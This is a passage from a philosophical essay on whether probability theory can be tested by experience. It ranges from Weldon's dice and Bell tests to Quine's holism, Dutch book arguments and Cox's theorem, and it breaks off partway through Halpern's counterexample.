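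Could anyone have blamed the axioms instead? It is hard to see how. Kolmogorov noted that the frequencies in any series of trials already behave as his axioms require. An event's frequency is at least 0, the frequency of "some outcome or other" is 1, and the number of fives plus the number of sixes is the number of dice that showed a five or a six. This would have been true of Weldon's record whatever the dice had done. (Bell tests, in which physicists compare measurements on pairs of particles that they can't all make together, are a harder case, because no single record contains all the frequencies.)

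### Errors that ignored the normal curve

Pearson then turned to a more ambitious application claim. Textbooks of his day taught that measurement errors follow the normal curve. The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect this if each error is the sum of many small independent errors, but that condition might not hold.

The astronomer George Airy had compared 636 observations of the Pole Star with the curve, found excellent agreement, and announced that this validated every investigation in his treatise. Pearson calculated that errors which followed the curve would fit it this badly only about once in 71 repetitions. Another textbook began from 1,000 shots at a line on a target, where the fit was so poor that chance would produce it only about 15 times in ten million. Pearson eventually found a good fit in his own errors when he bisected 500 lines by eye, but other people's errors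 with the same lines were lopsided. He thought the curve had become "a sort of fetish", and that its defenders should have checked the fit before calling it a law of nature.

This affected the belief that measurement errors generally meet the conditions of the central limit theorem, not the theorem itself. People had held that belief partly because the mathematics was so impressive.

### Bose–Einstein counting

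In physics, one model that failed had looked almost like part of logic. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two cells, left or right, which stand for two states of the same energy. If we label the particles A and B, there are four arrangements: both on the left, A left and B right, B left and A right, and both on the right. It seems natural to give each a probability of 1/4, which makes the chance of finding one particle in each cell 1/2.

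In 1924, the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose derived Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body by counting particles of light in a different way, and Einstein extended the method to atoms. Bose's method does not count exchanging two particles as a new case, so two particles that can each be in either of two states have three equally probable arrangements instead of four. Electrons follow a third rule, because two electrons cannot share a state.

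| Model | Both left | One in each | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable particles | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bose–Einstein counting | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Electrons (Fermi–Dirac counting) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entries in each row are non-negative and add up to 1, so all three models satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. Only experiments can show which model fits a given kind of particle. Counting light particles as distinguishable leads to Wien's older radiation formula, which measurements in 1900 had shown to fail at long wavelengths. Bose's counting leads to Planck's formula, which fits the measurements. Physicists rejected the first row as a description of light but kept the axioms.

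This was a more serious loss than the one with Weldon's dice, because for two centuries mathematicians had defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases, all equally likely. The definition has no rule for deciding which cases are equally likely, and with light, the choice everybody would have made was wrong.

### Cournot's principle

All these stories are missing a step. Weldon's total, like the 300 double sixes, doesn't strictly contradict the premise that the dice were fair. To reject a probability model, we need some rule for moving from "very improbable" to "false".

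The law of large numbers can't supply that rule, because its conclusion is about probabilities. It implies that a large deviation is improbable in a long series of trials. If we explain "improbable" as "rare when we repeat the whole series many times", we need the law again for the series of series, and so on without end.

In 1843, the French mathematician and philosopher Antoine-Augustin Cournot argued that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but the probability is so tiny that we call this physically impossible. He held that we give probability theory factual content only by treating such events as impossible. The modern form of Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Kolmogorov adopted it in the *Grundbegriffe*, writing that if P(A) is very small, we can be practically certain that A will not occur on a single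 trial. The principle is not one of his axioms and does not follow from them.

The words "singled out in advance" are essential. The exact sequence of Weldon's 315,672 results was extremely improbable on any reasonable model, yet it occurred. Without them, the principle would require us to reject every model, whatever happened.

It is also unclear how small a probability has to be before we can neglect it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon treated a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as practical certainty. The mathematician Émile Borel neglected probabilities of one in a million in human affairs, but required 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Pearson's figure of 1 in 62,500 would count against fair dice by Buffon's standard but not by Borel's. The one in five million for Weldon's total is small enough for both, if Borel's human scale applies to dice.

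A lottery raises a different problem. Suppose exactly one of a million tickets will win. Each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, so the principle lets us predict that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together, these predictions contradict the rule that one ticket wins. Kolmogorov remarked that when a very large number of assertions are each practically certain, we can't conclude anything about whether all of them are true. So we can use the principle for a few chosen predictions, but not for every improbable event at once. For the same reason, a researcher who runs thousands of tests should expect some of them to reject true models.

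German writers mostly rejected the principle. Emanuel Czuber, who wrote an influential textbook, objected that an event can still happen however small its probability. The philosopher Johannes von Kries thought Bernoulli's theorem showed only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes. Shafer and Vovk observe that this can look like a quibble about words, because either way we proceed as if the event will not happen. That seems right in practice, but the objection is fair as a point of logic, and it means that testing a probability model always involves deciding how much risk of error to accept.

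### Probability as a science of mass phenomena

Some distinguished mathematicians counted probability theory as part of physics, though so far it has looked like pure mathematics that people apply with varying success. In 1900, David Hilbert presented a list of open problems to a congress in Paris. The sixth was to find axioms for the parts of physics in which mathematics already played a leading role, and he singled out probability and mechanics.

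Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician who worked on aerodynamics, answered in 1919 with a theory that made probability a science of mass phenomena, much as mechanics is a science of moving bodies. His basic concept was the collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes with two properties:

- The frequency of each outcome approaches a fixed limit, and this limit is what "probability" means.
- The limit stays the same in any subsequence that we pick without knowing the outcomes in advance, so that nobody can improve their odds by choosing when to bet.

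Collectives idealize what people have observed. The proportion of sixes with a given die settles down, and gamblers have looked for winning systems for centuries without success. In a world where frequencies never settled, Kolmogorov's theorems would still be valid but would be of little use. On this view, stable frequencies are a fact of nature that the theory describes, as Newton's law describes attraction. The British philosopher Donald Gillies took up this position in the 1970s and proposed an explicit rule for when observed frequencies falsify a probability statement. Von Mises needed such a rule because a finite record is compatible with any limiting frequency.

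Kolmogorov gives this side some support. He credited von Mises with much of his own account of how the theory applies to the world, and he used the behaviour of frequencies to justify his axioms. In a 1939 letter he agreed that an analysis of the "real meaning" of the axioms should accompany them.

Giere's distinction doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies equally to Newton's laws. If we treat these laws as a definition of "Newtonian system", no observation can refute them, yet nobody concludes that mechanics is pure mathematics, so the distinction alone gives us no reason to treat probability differently.

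The best reply is that Newton's law and probability theory differ in scope. Newton claimed that *every* body attracts every other, and an astronomer couldn't save his law by declaring that Mercury wasn't a body. Von Mises made no such claim about every sequence of events. If the frequency of some outcome never settled, he could say that the sequence was not a collective and that his theory didn't cover it. He expected to find collectives in games of chance, in some statistical data and in parts of physics, and he thought we could sometimes confirm the two properties in the statistical data. Kolmogorov similarly held that the existence of a definite probability is a hypothesis we must verify or justify in each case.

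Mathematicians also had a technical objection. Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that a gambler who also varies the size of the bets can still beat some collectives, so von Mises's second property doesn't rule out every winning system. Most leading mathematicians preferred Kolmogorov's axioms. That settled which mathematics to use, but not whether "probability theory" should include claims about real frequencies. The theory has many successful predictions, and observation could refute it, only if it includes the claim that dice, births and radioactive atoms have stable frequencies as well as the axioms and theorems.

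### What a test would have to look like

Besides the frequentist and Bayesian concepts of probability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logical one, in which a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim. Weldon's count of 106,602 fives and sixes bears differently on "the probability of a five or a six is 1/3" under each of the three concepts.

If the probability is a long-run frequency, the count tests the statement directly and shows that it is almost certainly false. But one-off questions then have no probability. nLab's *Is probability theory a branch of mathematics?*, a discussion page on a mathematics wiki, gives the example of whether there was life on Mars a billion years ago. Practising statisticians are often less strict. Shafer (2016), in *What does “frequentist” mean?*, writes that philosophers use "frequentist" for people who identify probability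 with frequency, while statisticians use it for people who think that *some* probabilities are frequencies, that observations must be able to test a probability model, and that Cournot's principle provides the test.

On the logical interpretation, a probability depends on the evidence we have. Someone who knew only that a die has six faces, and had no reason to favour any of them, was right to give a five or a six a probability of 1/3. Weldon's count is new evidence and supports a new probability, but the old one was correct for the old evidence. Observation seems unable to refute such a claim, but an inconsistency in the method that produced it can count against it. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we know nothing else. How probable is it that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot?

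- If we spread our ignorance evenly over the length of the side, the answer is 1/2.
- If we spread it over the area of a face, which for such a cube is less than 1/4 of a square foot, the answer is 1/4.
- If we spread it over the volume, the answer is 1/8.

We had no more information in one case than in another, so "treat the possibilities alike" isn't a complete rule. Bose–Einstein counting raises the same problem in physics. We couldn't tell from ignorance alone whether to spread probability evenly over four arrangements or three, and physicists needed experiments to decide.

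If a probability is one person's degree of belief, Weldon's count can't make it false, since the person did have that belief. The axioms become a standard for beliefs to meet. Their defenders usually support them with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money in every outcome. Data still matter, because Bayes' theorem determines how the person's beliefs should change in response to them. Weldon's total is roughly 700,000 times as probable if the chance was 0.3377 as if it was 1/3. This overstates the case for bias, since he picked 0.3377 after seeing the data. But even if we spread the hypothesis of bias evenly over every chance from 0.30 to 0.37, the total is about 20,000 times as probable with biased dice as with fair ones. Someone who began with a 1% suspicion of bias would end up more than 99% sure of it.

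This calculation needs the alternative hypothesis, but not Cournot's principle or a threshold for "very small". A Bayesian who had considered only the hypothesis that the dice were fair would have kept believing it after any number of throws, while Pearson's test could cast doubt on it before anybody had suggested what was wrong with the dice.

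## Whether experience can confirm or refute mathematics

Statisticians gave up the assumption that Weldon's dice were fair and kept the axioms of probability. But Euclidean geometry, which nearly everyone had counted as mathematics, turned out to be false of the physical world, and some philosophers have concluded that observation could overturn any part of mathematics.

### Pure and physical geometry

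Around 300 BC, Euclid derived his geometry from a short list of postulates. He proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. For two thousand years people took this to be a fact about space as well as a theorem, and in the eighteenth century Immanuel Kant argued that we can be certain of such facts without observing anything. Nineteenth-century mathematicians then found other geometries, just as consistent as Euclid's, in which the angles add up to more or less than 180°, so consistency could not show which geometry space has.

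According to general relativity, space near a massive body is not Euclidean. Suppose three spacecraft sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the Sun and send one another laser beams that graze its surface. The beams bend towards the Sun, so the sides of the triangle bulge outwards, and its angles add up to about 4.5 arcseconds more than 180°.

Einstein (1921), in *Geometry and Experience*, addressed whether this refutes Euclid by dividing geometry in two. In "purely axiomatic" geometry, the words "point" and "straight line" have only the meaning the axioms give them, so the theorems are certain but are not about anything real. "Practical" geometry adds the statement that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclid's geometry allows. This addition makes geometry a natural science that can be false, and Einstein considered it the oldest branch of physics. The philosopher Rudolf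 Carnap distinguished pure from physical geometry in much the same way. Pure geometry is a formal framework, and the statement Einstein adds is an application claim.

Einstein thought he could not have found general relativity without this distinction. He had considered measuring a spinning disc with small rods. By special relativity, rods laid along the moving rim contract and rods laid along a radius do not. More rods therefore fit around the rim than Euclid's geometry implies, and the measured circumference divided by the measured diameter is greater than π. Only someone who thinks of geometry as a claim about rods would see this as a reason to give up Euclid's geometry.

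The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had argued instead that we can never test geometry by itself, only together with the laws of physics. An astronomer could keep Euclid and explain the spacecraft's result by adding a law that gravity pulls light off straight lines. Einstein agreed in principle, since rods and clocks are made of atoms and a finished physics would derive their behaviour instead of assuming it. But physics was far from finished, and Einstein thought that meanwhile we could check the assumption behind our measurements, which is that two rods or clocks that agree once will agree whenever they meet again. His evidence was that atoms of the same element emit light at the same sharp frequencies despite their very different histories.

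### Quine's argument

In Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Poincaré's "G plus P" in effect grows to take in the whole of science. The argument has four steps:

1. No hypothesis has observable consequences by itself. Newton's law needed a list of planets.
2. Scientists also use mathematics and logic to derive their predictions, so these are among the premises.
3. When a prediction succeeds, the observation supports all the premises together, including the mathematics.
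4. When a prediction fails, we learn only that something in the whole set is wrong, so we could revise any part of it, even the mathematics or the logic.

Quine concluded that "no statement is immune to revision". His example was the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement is either true or not true. Some people had proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics, and he saw no difference in principle between dropping it and replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's. He also thought we could keep any statement if we changed enough of the others, or dismissed the conflicting experience as a hallucination.

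We would give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street more readily than set theory. Quine said this is because we want to disturb our other beliefs as little as possible and keep our laws simple. He thought mathematics and geography differ only in degree.

The third step became the basis of the indispensability argument, which philosophers name after Quine and Hilary Putnam. Its first premise is that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without. Its second is that these theories cannot do without numbers and sets, and it concludes that we should believe in them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* notes that the first premise rests partly on holism, the doctrine of the third step. It also reports that the argument led Quine to accept some of the theory of infinite sets,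 but that he saw no reason to go beyond the "constructible" sets, which mathematicians can define in stages. Putnam later rejected key elements of the argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*.

The first two steps seem right, but the third doesn't follow from them. The fourth is right as a point of logic. Suppose we throw a die and toss a coin. The statement "the die shows an even number and the coin shows heads" has a probability of 1/4. If we learn that the die shows an even number, that probability rises to 1/2, but the probability of heads stays at 1/2. So evidence can support a combination of claims without supporting each of them. Walker (2025), in *The Enhanced Enhanced Indispensability Argument*, describes confirmation holism as "now widely rejected".

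### Why success might not reach the mathematics

The American philosopher Elliott Sober objected that a test always compares hypotheses. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the first makes it more probable than the second does. Weldon's total favoured biased dice over fair ones, but statisticians used the same arithmetic to calculate both probabilities, so the comparison could not favour that arithmetic over any alternative. Newton's supporters and their rivals also shared their arithmetic, so the discovery of Neptune was no evidence for it.

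If nobody has proposed a rival to our arithmetic, Sober's objection shows only that science hasn't tested it, not that it can't. He would have to accept that evidence can bear on mathematics if two rival theories used different mathematics and made different predictions.

In *Mathematical Application and the No Confirmation Thesis*, Boyce tries to close the gap with an idea from the philosopher Hartry Field. A mathematical theory is conservative if adding it to any set of non-mathematical statements lets us derive no new non-mathematical statements. For example, suppose there are exactly two coins on a table and exactly three others on the floor. We can use arithmetic to conclude that there are five coins in all, but we could reach the same conclusion by logic alone, with a longer derivation that spells out "there is a coin, and another coin" and so on.

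Boyce's proof assumes that the mathematics used in science is conservative. Suppose an observation confirmed some piece of pure mathematics. That mathematics must then have led us to expect something that our other beliefs did not. According to Boyce, it could do this only by implying a new non-mathematical statement. But conservative mathematics implies no such statement, so the observation cannot have confirmed the mathematics.

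Field proved that a version of standard set theory is conservative, and mathematicians can define Kolmogorov's probability spaces within set theory, so the result covers them too. It does not cover von Mises's claim that the frequencies of results from real dice settle down, because that claim has consequences for dice. Conservativeness is therefore a useful test of whether someone means only the mathematics by "probability theory".

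A follower of Quine could object that Boyce has made the conclusion true by definition. Boyce argues that a mathematical theory that ruled out some observation in advance would be unsuitable for science, because using it would prejudge the results. That is a good reason for scientists to want conservative mathematics, but it also means that if an experiment overturned a piece of mathematics, Boyce could reply that the mathematics had never been suitable. Boyce also reports a different objection from Mark Colyvan, who defends the indispensability argument. Colyvan argues that if physicists found they could do without mathematics, that would be an empirical reason to doubt that mathematics is true. Such a finding would weaken the case for the existence of numbers, but it's hard to see how it would make any proof invalid.

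Penelope Maddy, an American philosopher of mathematics, objects to Quine by appealing to what scientists and mathematicians do. In *On the question of realism*, Maddy (2020) points out that scientists make many kinds of assumption in their best theories. They treat a fluid as continuous while knowing that it consists of molecules, and they treat space-time as continuous without knowing whether it is. So they can't be taking a theory's success as support for everything in it.

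Her main example is the atom. Atoms were part of the best chemical theory for decades, but some scientists considered them a useful fiction until Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century. Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, and his results convinced most of the doubters. If the success of the whole theory had been enough to establish that atoms exist, Perrin would have had nothing left to establish.

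Mathematicians don't behave as Quine's argument suggests either. When they disagree about the axioms of set theory, they don't ask which axioms physicists need. If physicists discovered that space-time is grainy, they might stop describing it with continuous quantities, but mathematicians would not retract the theorems of calculus.

Michael Resnik has a version of the indispensability argument that avoids these examples. Scientists need mathematics to derive anything, even from an idealization they know to be false, so doing science commits them to the mathematics whether or not they believe the theory. This may be a good reason to accept mathematics, but it isn't a test, because no outcome of the research would have counted against the mathematics.

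### Arithmetic and counterexamples

John Stuart Mill had defended a simpler empiricism in 1843. He thought arithmetic generalizes from experience, and that "two and one make three" records what we find when we rearrange pebbles. In 1884 the German logician Gottlob Frege asked which observed fact the definition of 777,864 could record. He also accused Mill of confusing arithmetic with its applications. If we pour 50 ml of alcohol into 50 ml of water, we get about 96 ml of liquid. We conclude that the volumes of these liquids don't add up as numbers do, not that 50 + 50 = 96.

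Frege seems to have won this argument, although Mill was probably right about how children learn arithmetic. Mill could still say that we would have no use for numbers if nothing in the world stayed put long enough to be counted. But arithmetic could be useless in such a world without being false, as probability theory could be in a world without stable frequencies.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher, made a better case for a likeness between mathematics and science. In *Proofs and Refutations*, which grew out of his 1961 thesis, he follows the history of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

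V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians who had accepted a proof of the formula had to find the hidden assumption in the proof, restrict the theorem, or deny that the hollow cube was the kind of solid they had meant. Lakatos called mathematics "quasi-empirical" because a false consequence can discredit the premises, as it does in science.

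Such a discovery can even come from a machine. Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers (of positive whole numbers) to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The counterexample to Euler's conjecture about sums of powers came from a computer's output, which is a kind of experience. But the computer was only needed to find the sum, which anybody can check with a pencil. Nobody measured a physical quantity to refute the conjecture. Lakatos shows convincingly that mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes correct their definitions in the light of examples, but his examples are mathematical.

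### Bell tests

Quantum mechanics is the kind of case that Sober's objection left open, because physicists calculate its probabilities with different mathematics. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found that some quantum predictions conflict with a very natural probability model. The usual test, from 1969, is named CHSH after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt.

A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, in distant laboratories. Each of them chooses between two measurements, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose every pair of particles carries an answer for each possible measurement: a and a′ for Alice's two, b and b′ for Bob's two. Suppose also that Bob's answers don't depend on which measurement Alice chooses, nor hers on his. This second assumption is locality. For each pair of particles,

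ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

If b and b′ are equal, then b − b′ is 0 and b + b′ is 2 or −2. If they differ, b + b′ is 0 and b − b′ is 2 or −2. Either way, the whole expression is 2 or −2. Now suppose that the four values have a joint distribution, which means a probability for each of the 16 combinations of +1 and −1. The average of the expression must then lie between −2 and 2. Writing E for an average,

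S = E(ab) + E(ab′) + E(a′b) − E(a′b′), and −2 ≤ S ≤ 2.

Alice and Bob can each make only one measurement on a given pair of particles, so they have to estimate the four averages from different pairs. To combine the estimates, they must also assume that their choices of measurement are independent of the values the particles carry.

When two particles are entangled, quantum mechanics describes them by a single shared state. For a suitable state and the best choice of measurements, it gives these probabilities:

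| Measurements | Both +1 | Both −1 | Alice +1, Bob −1 | Alice −1, Bob +1 | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.707 |
| a and b′ | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.707 |
| a′ and b | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.707 |
| a′ and b′ | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.427 | −0.707 |

The average products give S = 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83. The exact value is 2√2, and Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that quantum mechanics allows nothing higher.

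Experiments since the 1970s had found values above 2, but each left a loophole. In some, the laboratories were close enough for a signal to pass between them in time. In others, the detectors missed most of the particles, and those they detected might not have been typical. In 2015 a team at Delft University of Technology closed both loopholes in one experiment. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 km apart, and in 245 trials they found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20.

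The result is easier to judge as a score. A trial counts as a win if the product is +1, except when Alice and Bob measure a′ and b′, where it must be −1. Under the assumptions that led to the limit of 2, they can expect to win at most three quarters of the trials, or about 184. The Delft team won 196, and the probability of doing so well by luck was at most 0.039, or about one in 26. Buffon would not have treated a probability that large as negligible, and Borel's threshold was even lower. But two other groups got much stronger statistical results with light particles later that year, and few physicists now doubt that S can exceed 2.

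These experiments can't have refuted the algebra. If each row of a table has four values, all +1 or −1, then S is between −2 and 2, whatever the values are. The laboratories' records are different because each row has only two of the four values.

They did not refute Kolmogorov's axioms either. In each row of the table above, the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. If Alice and Bob choose their measurements by tossing fair coins, we can combine the rows in a single model by multiplying every entry by 1/4, which gives 16 probabilities that again add up to 1. But no joint distribution over a, a′, b and b′ reproduces all four rows. The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that such a distribution exists only if S, and the similar sums with the minus sign in another place, all lie between −2 and 2.

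The experiments therefore refuted an application claim with several parts, and physicists disagree about which part to give up. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics gives up locality. Particles have definite positions, but what Alice does can instantly affect Bob's particle. Bob's result for b may then depend on Alice's choice, so four values are no longer enough to describe a pair, and the limit of 2 doesn't follow. Other physicists deny that a measurement nobody made has a result. A few suggest that the choices of measurement were not independent of the particles. None of these responses changes the axioms of probability.

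Some physicists prefer to describe the outcome as a failure of classical probability. Quantum mechanics uses a more general calculus, which assigns probabilities to subspaces of a vector space (lines and planes through the origin, for example) instead of to sets of outcomes. It agrees with Kolmogorov's axioms for any single measurement, much as Riemann's geometry agrees with Euclid's in a small enough region. This description is reasonable, but it refers to people's mistaken expectation that one set Ω would cover every property of a particle at once, not to a false theorem.

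### Putnam's quantum logic

Putnam went further and argued in a 1968 paper that quantum mechanics had refuted a law of logic, the distributive law. Under this law, if P is true, and Q or R is true, then either P and Q are both true, or P and R are both true. Putnam was taking up a proposal that the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann had made in 1936.

An electron's spin, measured along any axis, is either up or down. Let P be "the spin is up along the x-axis", Q "the spin is up along the z-axis" and R "the spin is down along the z-axis". In quantum logic, each statement corresponds to a line through the origin of a plane. "And" means the overlap of two spaces, and "or" means the smallest space through the origin that contains both.

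- "Q or R" is the whole plane, so "P and (Q or R)" is the line P.
- "P and Q" is only the point where two lines cross, which stands for a statement that is never true. The same goes for "P and R".

On this reading, "P and (Q or R)" can be true when "(P and Q) or (P and R)" is false. Putnam compared the case to geometry. People had thought Euclid's geometry could not be false of space, but physicists gave it up because physics became simpler without it. He thought that we should give up the distributive law for the same reason, and that the paradoxes of quantum mechanics would then disappear.

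Few philosophers accepted Putnam's proposal to drop the distributive law. Michael Dummett argued that Putnam could not drop it and still hold, as he wanted to, that electrons have definite properties before anybody measures them. Saul Kripke objected that we can't choose a logic by comparing the consequences of several, because we already need logic to work out the consequences. Physicists prove their theorems about subspaces with ordinary logic, including the distributive law. Quine wrote in 1970 that someone who denies a law of logic has only changed the subject, which is hard to reconcile with his position in 1951. Putnam eventually abandoned the proposal. The lattice of subspaces is still respectable mathematics, but it did not replace the logic that people reason with.

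### A difference of kind or of degree

Quine was right about how people choose frameworks. Experience helps physicists decide whether to describe space with Euclid's geometry or Riemann's, and whether to count photons in Bose's way. Some of these choices are so entrenched that we hardly notice making them, and entrenchment seems to be a matter of degree.

But when physicists stopped using Euclid's geometry to describe the space around the Sun, they didn't withdraw any of his theorems, and architects went on using them. Like the law of large numbers, those theorems state only what follows if certain conditions hold. Hall's exponent for gravity was a claim about how bodies attract one another, so when astronomers gave it up, no part of his proposal remained true. The theorems therefore differ in kind from Hall's proposal, however reluctant people are to revise either.

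A follower of Quine could still reply that claiming a conclusion "follows" relies on logic, which we might one day have reason to revise too. Nobody can rule this out, although the most serious attempt to revise logic failed. But astronomers used the same logic to derive Neptune's position from Newton's law, so such a revision would threaten Newton's theory as much as Kolmogorov's. The possibility of revising logic therefore gives us no reason to demand predictions from probability theory in particular.

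## What counts as evidence for a formal framework

Even if probability theory doesn't need a successful prediction like Newtonian gravity's prediction of Neptune, we still need some reason to use it instead of another set of rules for handling uncertainty. Its defenders usually say that its axioms are consistent, that it captures what people meant by "likely", that its rules follow from simpler assumptions, and that methods built on it work.

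### Consistency and proof

We can show that a set of axioms contains no contradiction by finding one thing that satisfies them all. A fair die satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, so any contradiction among them would also be a contradiction in the arithmetic of sixths.

A framework can be consistent and have provable theorems but still be useless, because a proof only shows what follows from the framework's definitions. Suppose we measure belief with only three numbers: 0 for what we think impossible, 1 for what we are certain of, and 1/2 for everything in between. This scheme is consistent, and we can prove small theorems about it, for example that a statement gets 1/2 whenever its denial does. But rain tomorrow and rolling ten sixes in a row both get 1/2, so these numbers wouldn't help a farmer decide whether to cover a crop.

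### Carnap's criteria

Rudolf Carnap had a method for judging definitions. He called it explication, and it consists of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he looked for four things in the replacement:

- **Similarity.** It should preserve many of the old concept's intended uses, but not necessarily all of them. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them.
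- **Exactness.** It should have clear rules of use, if possible within a precise language.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help us to state general laws or connect the subject with theories that already work.
- **Simplicity.** This matters only between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

The three-number framework is exact and very simple, but it isn't fruitful. Probability is much more fruitful, as Carnap's own example, the concept of confirmation, shows. When scientists say that data confirm a theory, they may mean that the theory is now probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold, or only that it is more probable than before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). The two sixes from the box of dice raised the probability of the weighted die from 0.1 to 0.5, which is confirmation in the weaker sense but not in the stronger one. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several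 plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions were about one meaning and some about the other, and that the paradox disappears once we separate the two meanings.

This is a success that a metaphor could not have had, even though nobody observed anything new. It also seems close to what Ngo wanted when he asked Yudkowsky for a way to tell well-defined concepts from suggestive ones.

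The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that someone who replaces a concept has changed the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so we lose nothing when they disappear. His reply works for Hempel's paradox, but it works less well where people disagree about what the old concept was for, and his criteria don't settle such disagreements. He also thought that no replacement is the only correct one and that several can coexist for different purposes. So meeting his criteria can be a reason to use probability, but it can't show that anyone has to use it.

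### A Dutch book

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tried to show just that. Suppose a person's credence in a statement, meaning their degree of belief as a number, is also the price in dollars at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. If they have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, a bookmaker can sell them both bets for $0.60 each. They pay $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains, so they are certain to lose $0.20.

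| Weather | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the bets instead, for $0.80, and collect the dollar. The Dutch book theorem generalizes this to any betting prices that break the axioms of probability. Some set of bets at those prices will lose the person money in every outcome. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices that obey the axioms never allow a sure loss from a finite set of bets. The converse is essential because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if people who obeyed them could also face a sure loss.

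Both theorems are correct, but the conclusion that rational people must obey the axioms needs further premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes several premises that critics reject.

One is the link between credences and prices. A person can be 60% confident of rain and dislike gambling.

Another assumption is that someone who would accept each of two bets on its own would also accept both together. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either bet, but he won't make both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

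Critics also deny that exposure to a sure loss shows irrationality. The same credences also make a sure gain possible, since someone who sold both bets at $0.60 would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He answers the objection by letting people accept bets that are fair or better than fair.

Ramsey's own remarks suggest reading the Dutch book argument as a test of consistency, which applies whether or not a bookmaker exploits the bettor. Someone willing to pay $1.20 for a set of bets that is certain to return $1 values the same thing at two prices, depending on how it is described. I think this is the best version of the argument, though it still assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately.

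The probability axioms are also very demanding for people in mathematics. The millionth decimal digit of π is necessarily even or necessarily odd, so a strict version of the axioms permits only a credence of 0 or 1 that it is even. Yet before anyone has calculated the digit, a credence of 1/2 seems sensible. A Dutch book is therefore stronger evidence of a defect in an ideal reasoner's evaluations than of a mistake by an ordinary person.

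### Cox's theorem and Halpern's counterexample

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that we can measure the plausibility of V given U by a real number, Bel(V | U), and that two conditions hold:

- The plausibility of "not V" depends only on the plausibility of V. In symbols, Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U)) for some function S.
- The plausibility of "V and W" depends only on how plausible V is and how plausible W is once we assume V. In symbols, Bel(V and W | U) = F(Bel(W | V and U), Bel(V | U)) for some function F.

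Cox assumed that a function S gives the plausibility that a claim is false from the plausibility that it is true, and that a function F gives the plausibility of two claims together from the plausibility of the first and the plausibility of the second given the first. For instance, the plausibility of getting both rain and wind should depend only on how plausible rain is and how plausible wind is if it rains. Cox added some conditions on the smoothness of S and F. His theorem states that we can then rescale the plausibilities so that they obey the rules of probability, with S becoming 1 − x and F becoming multiplication. Edwin Jaynes made this result central to his case for probability as an extension of logic.

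The two main conditions aren't enough by themselves. The three-number framework satisfies both, with S(x) = 1 − x and F equal to the smaller of its two inputs. But no rescaling turns it into probability, because three mutually exclusive outcomes would each need probability 1/2. Later versions of the theorem exclude this framework by requiring that F rise whenever either input rises.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that even this isn't enough. His 1999 paper, *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, gives an example with only twelve possible outcomes. He takes an ordinary probability distribution and changes it in one place by a tiny amount, δ. The new function still meets both of Cox's conditions, with infinitely differentiable S and F, but no rescaling turns it into a probability.

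The trouble lies in a step where the proof needs F to be associative, as multiplication is:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

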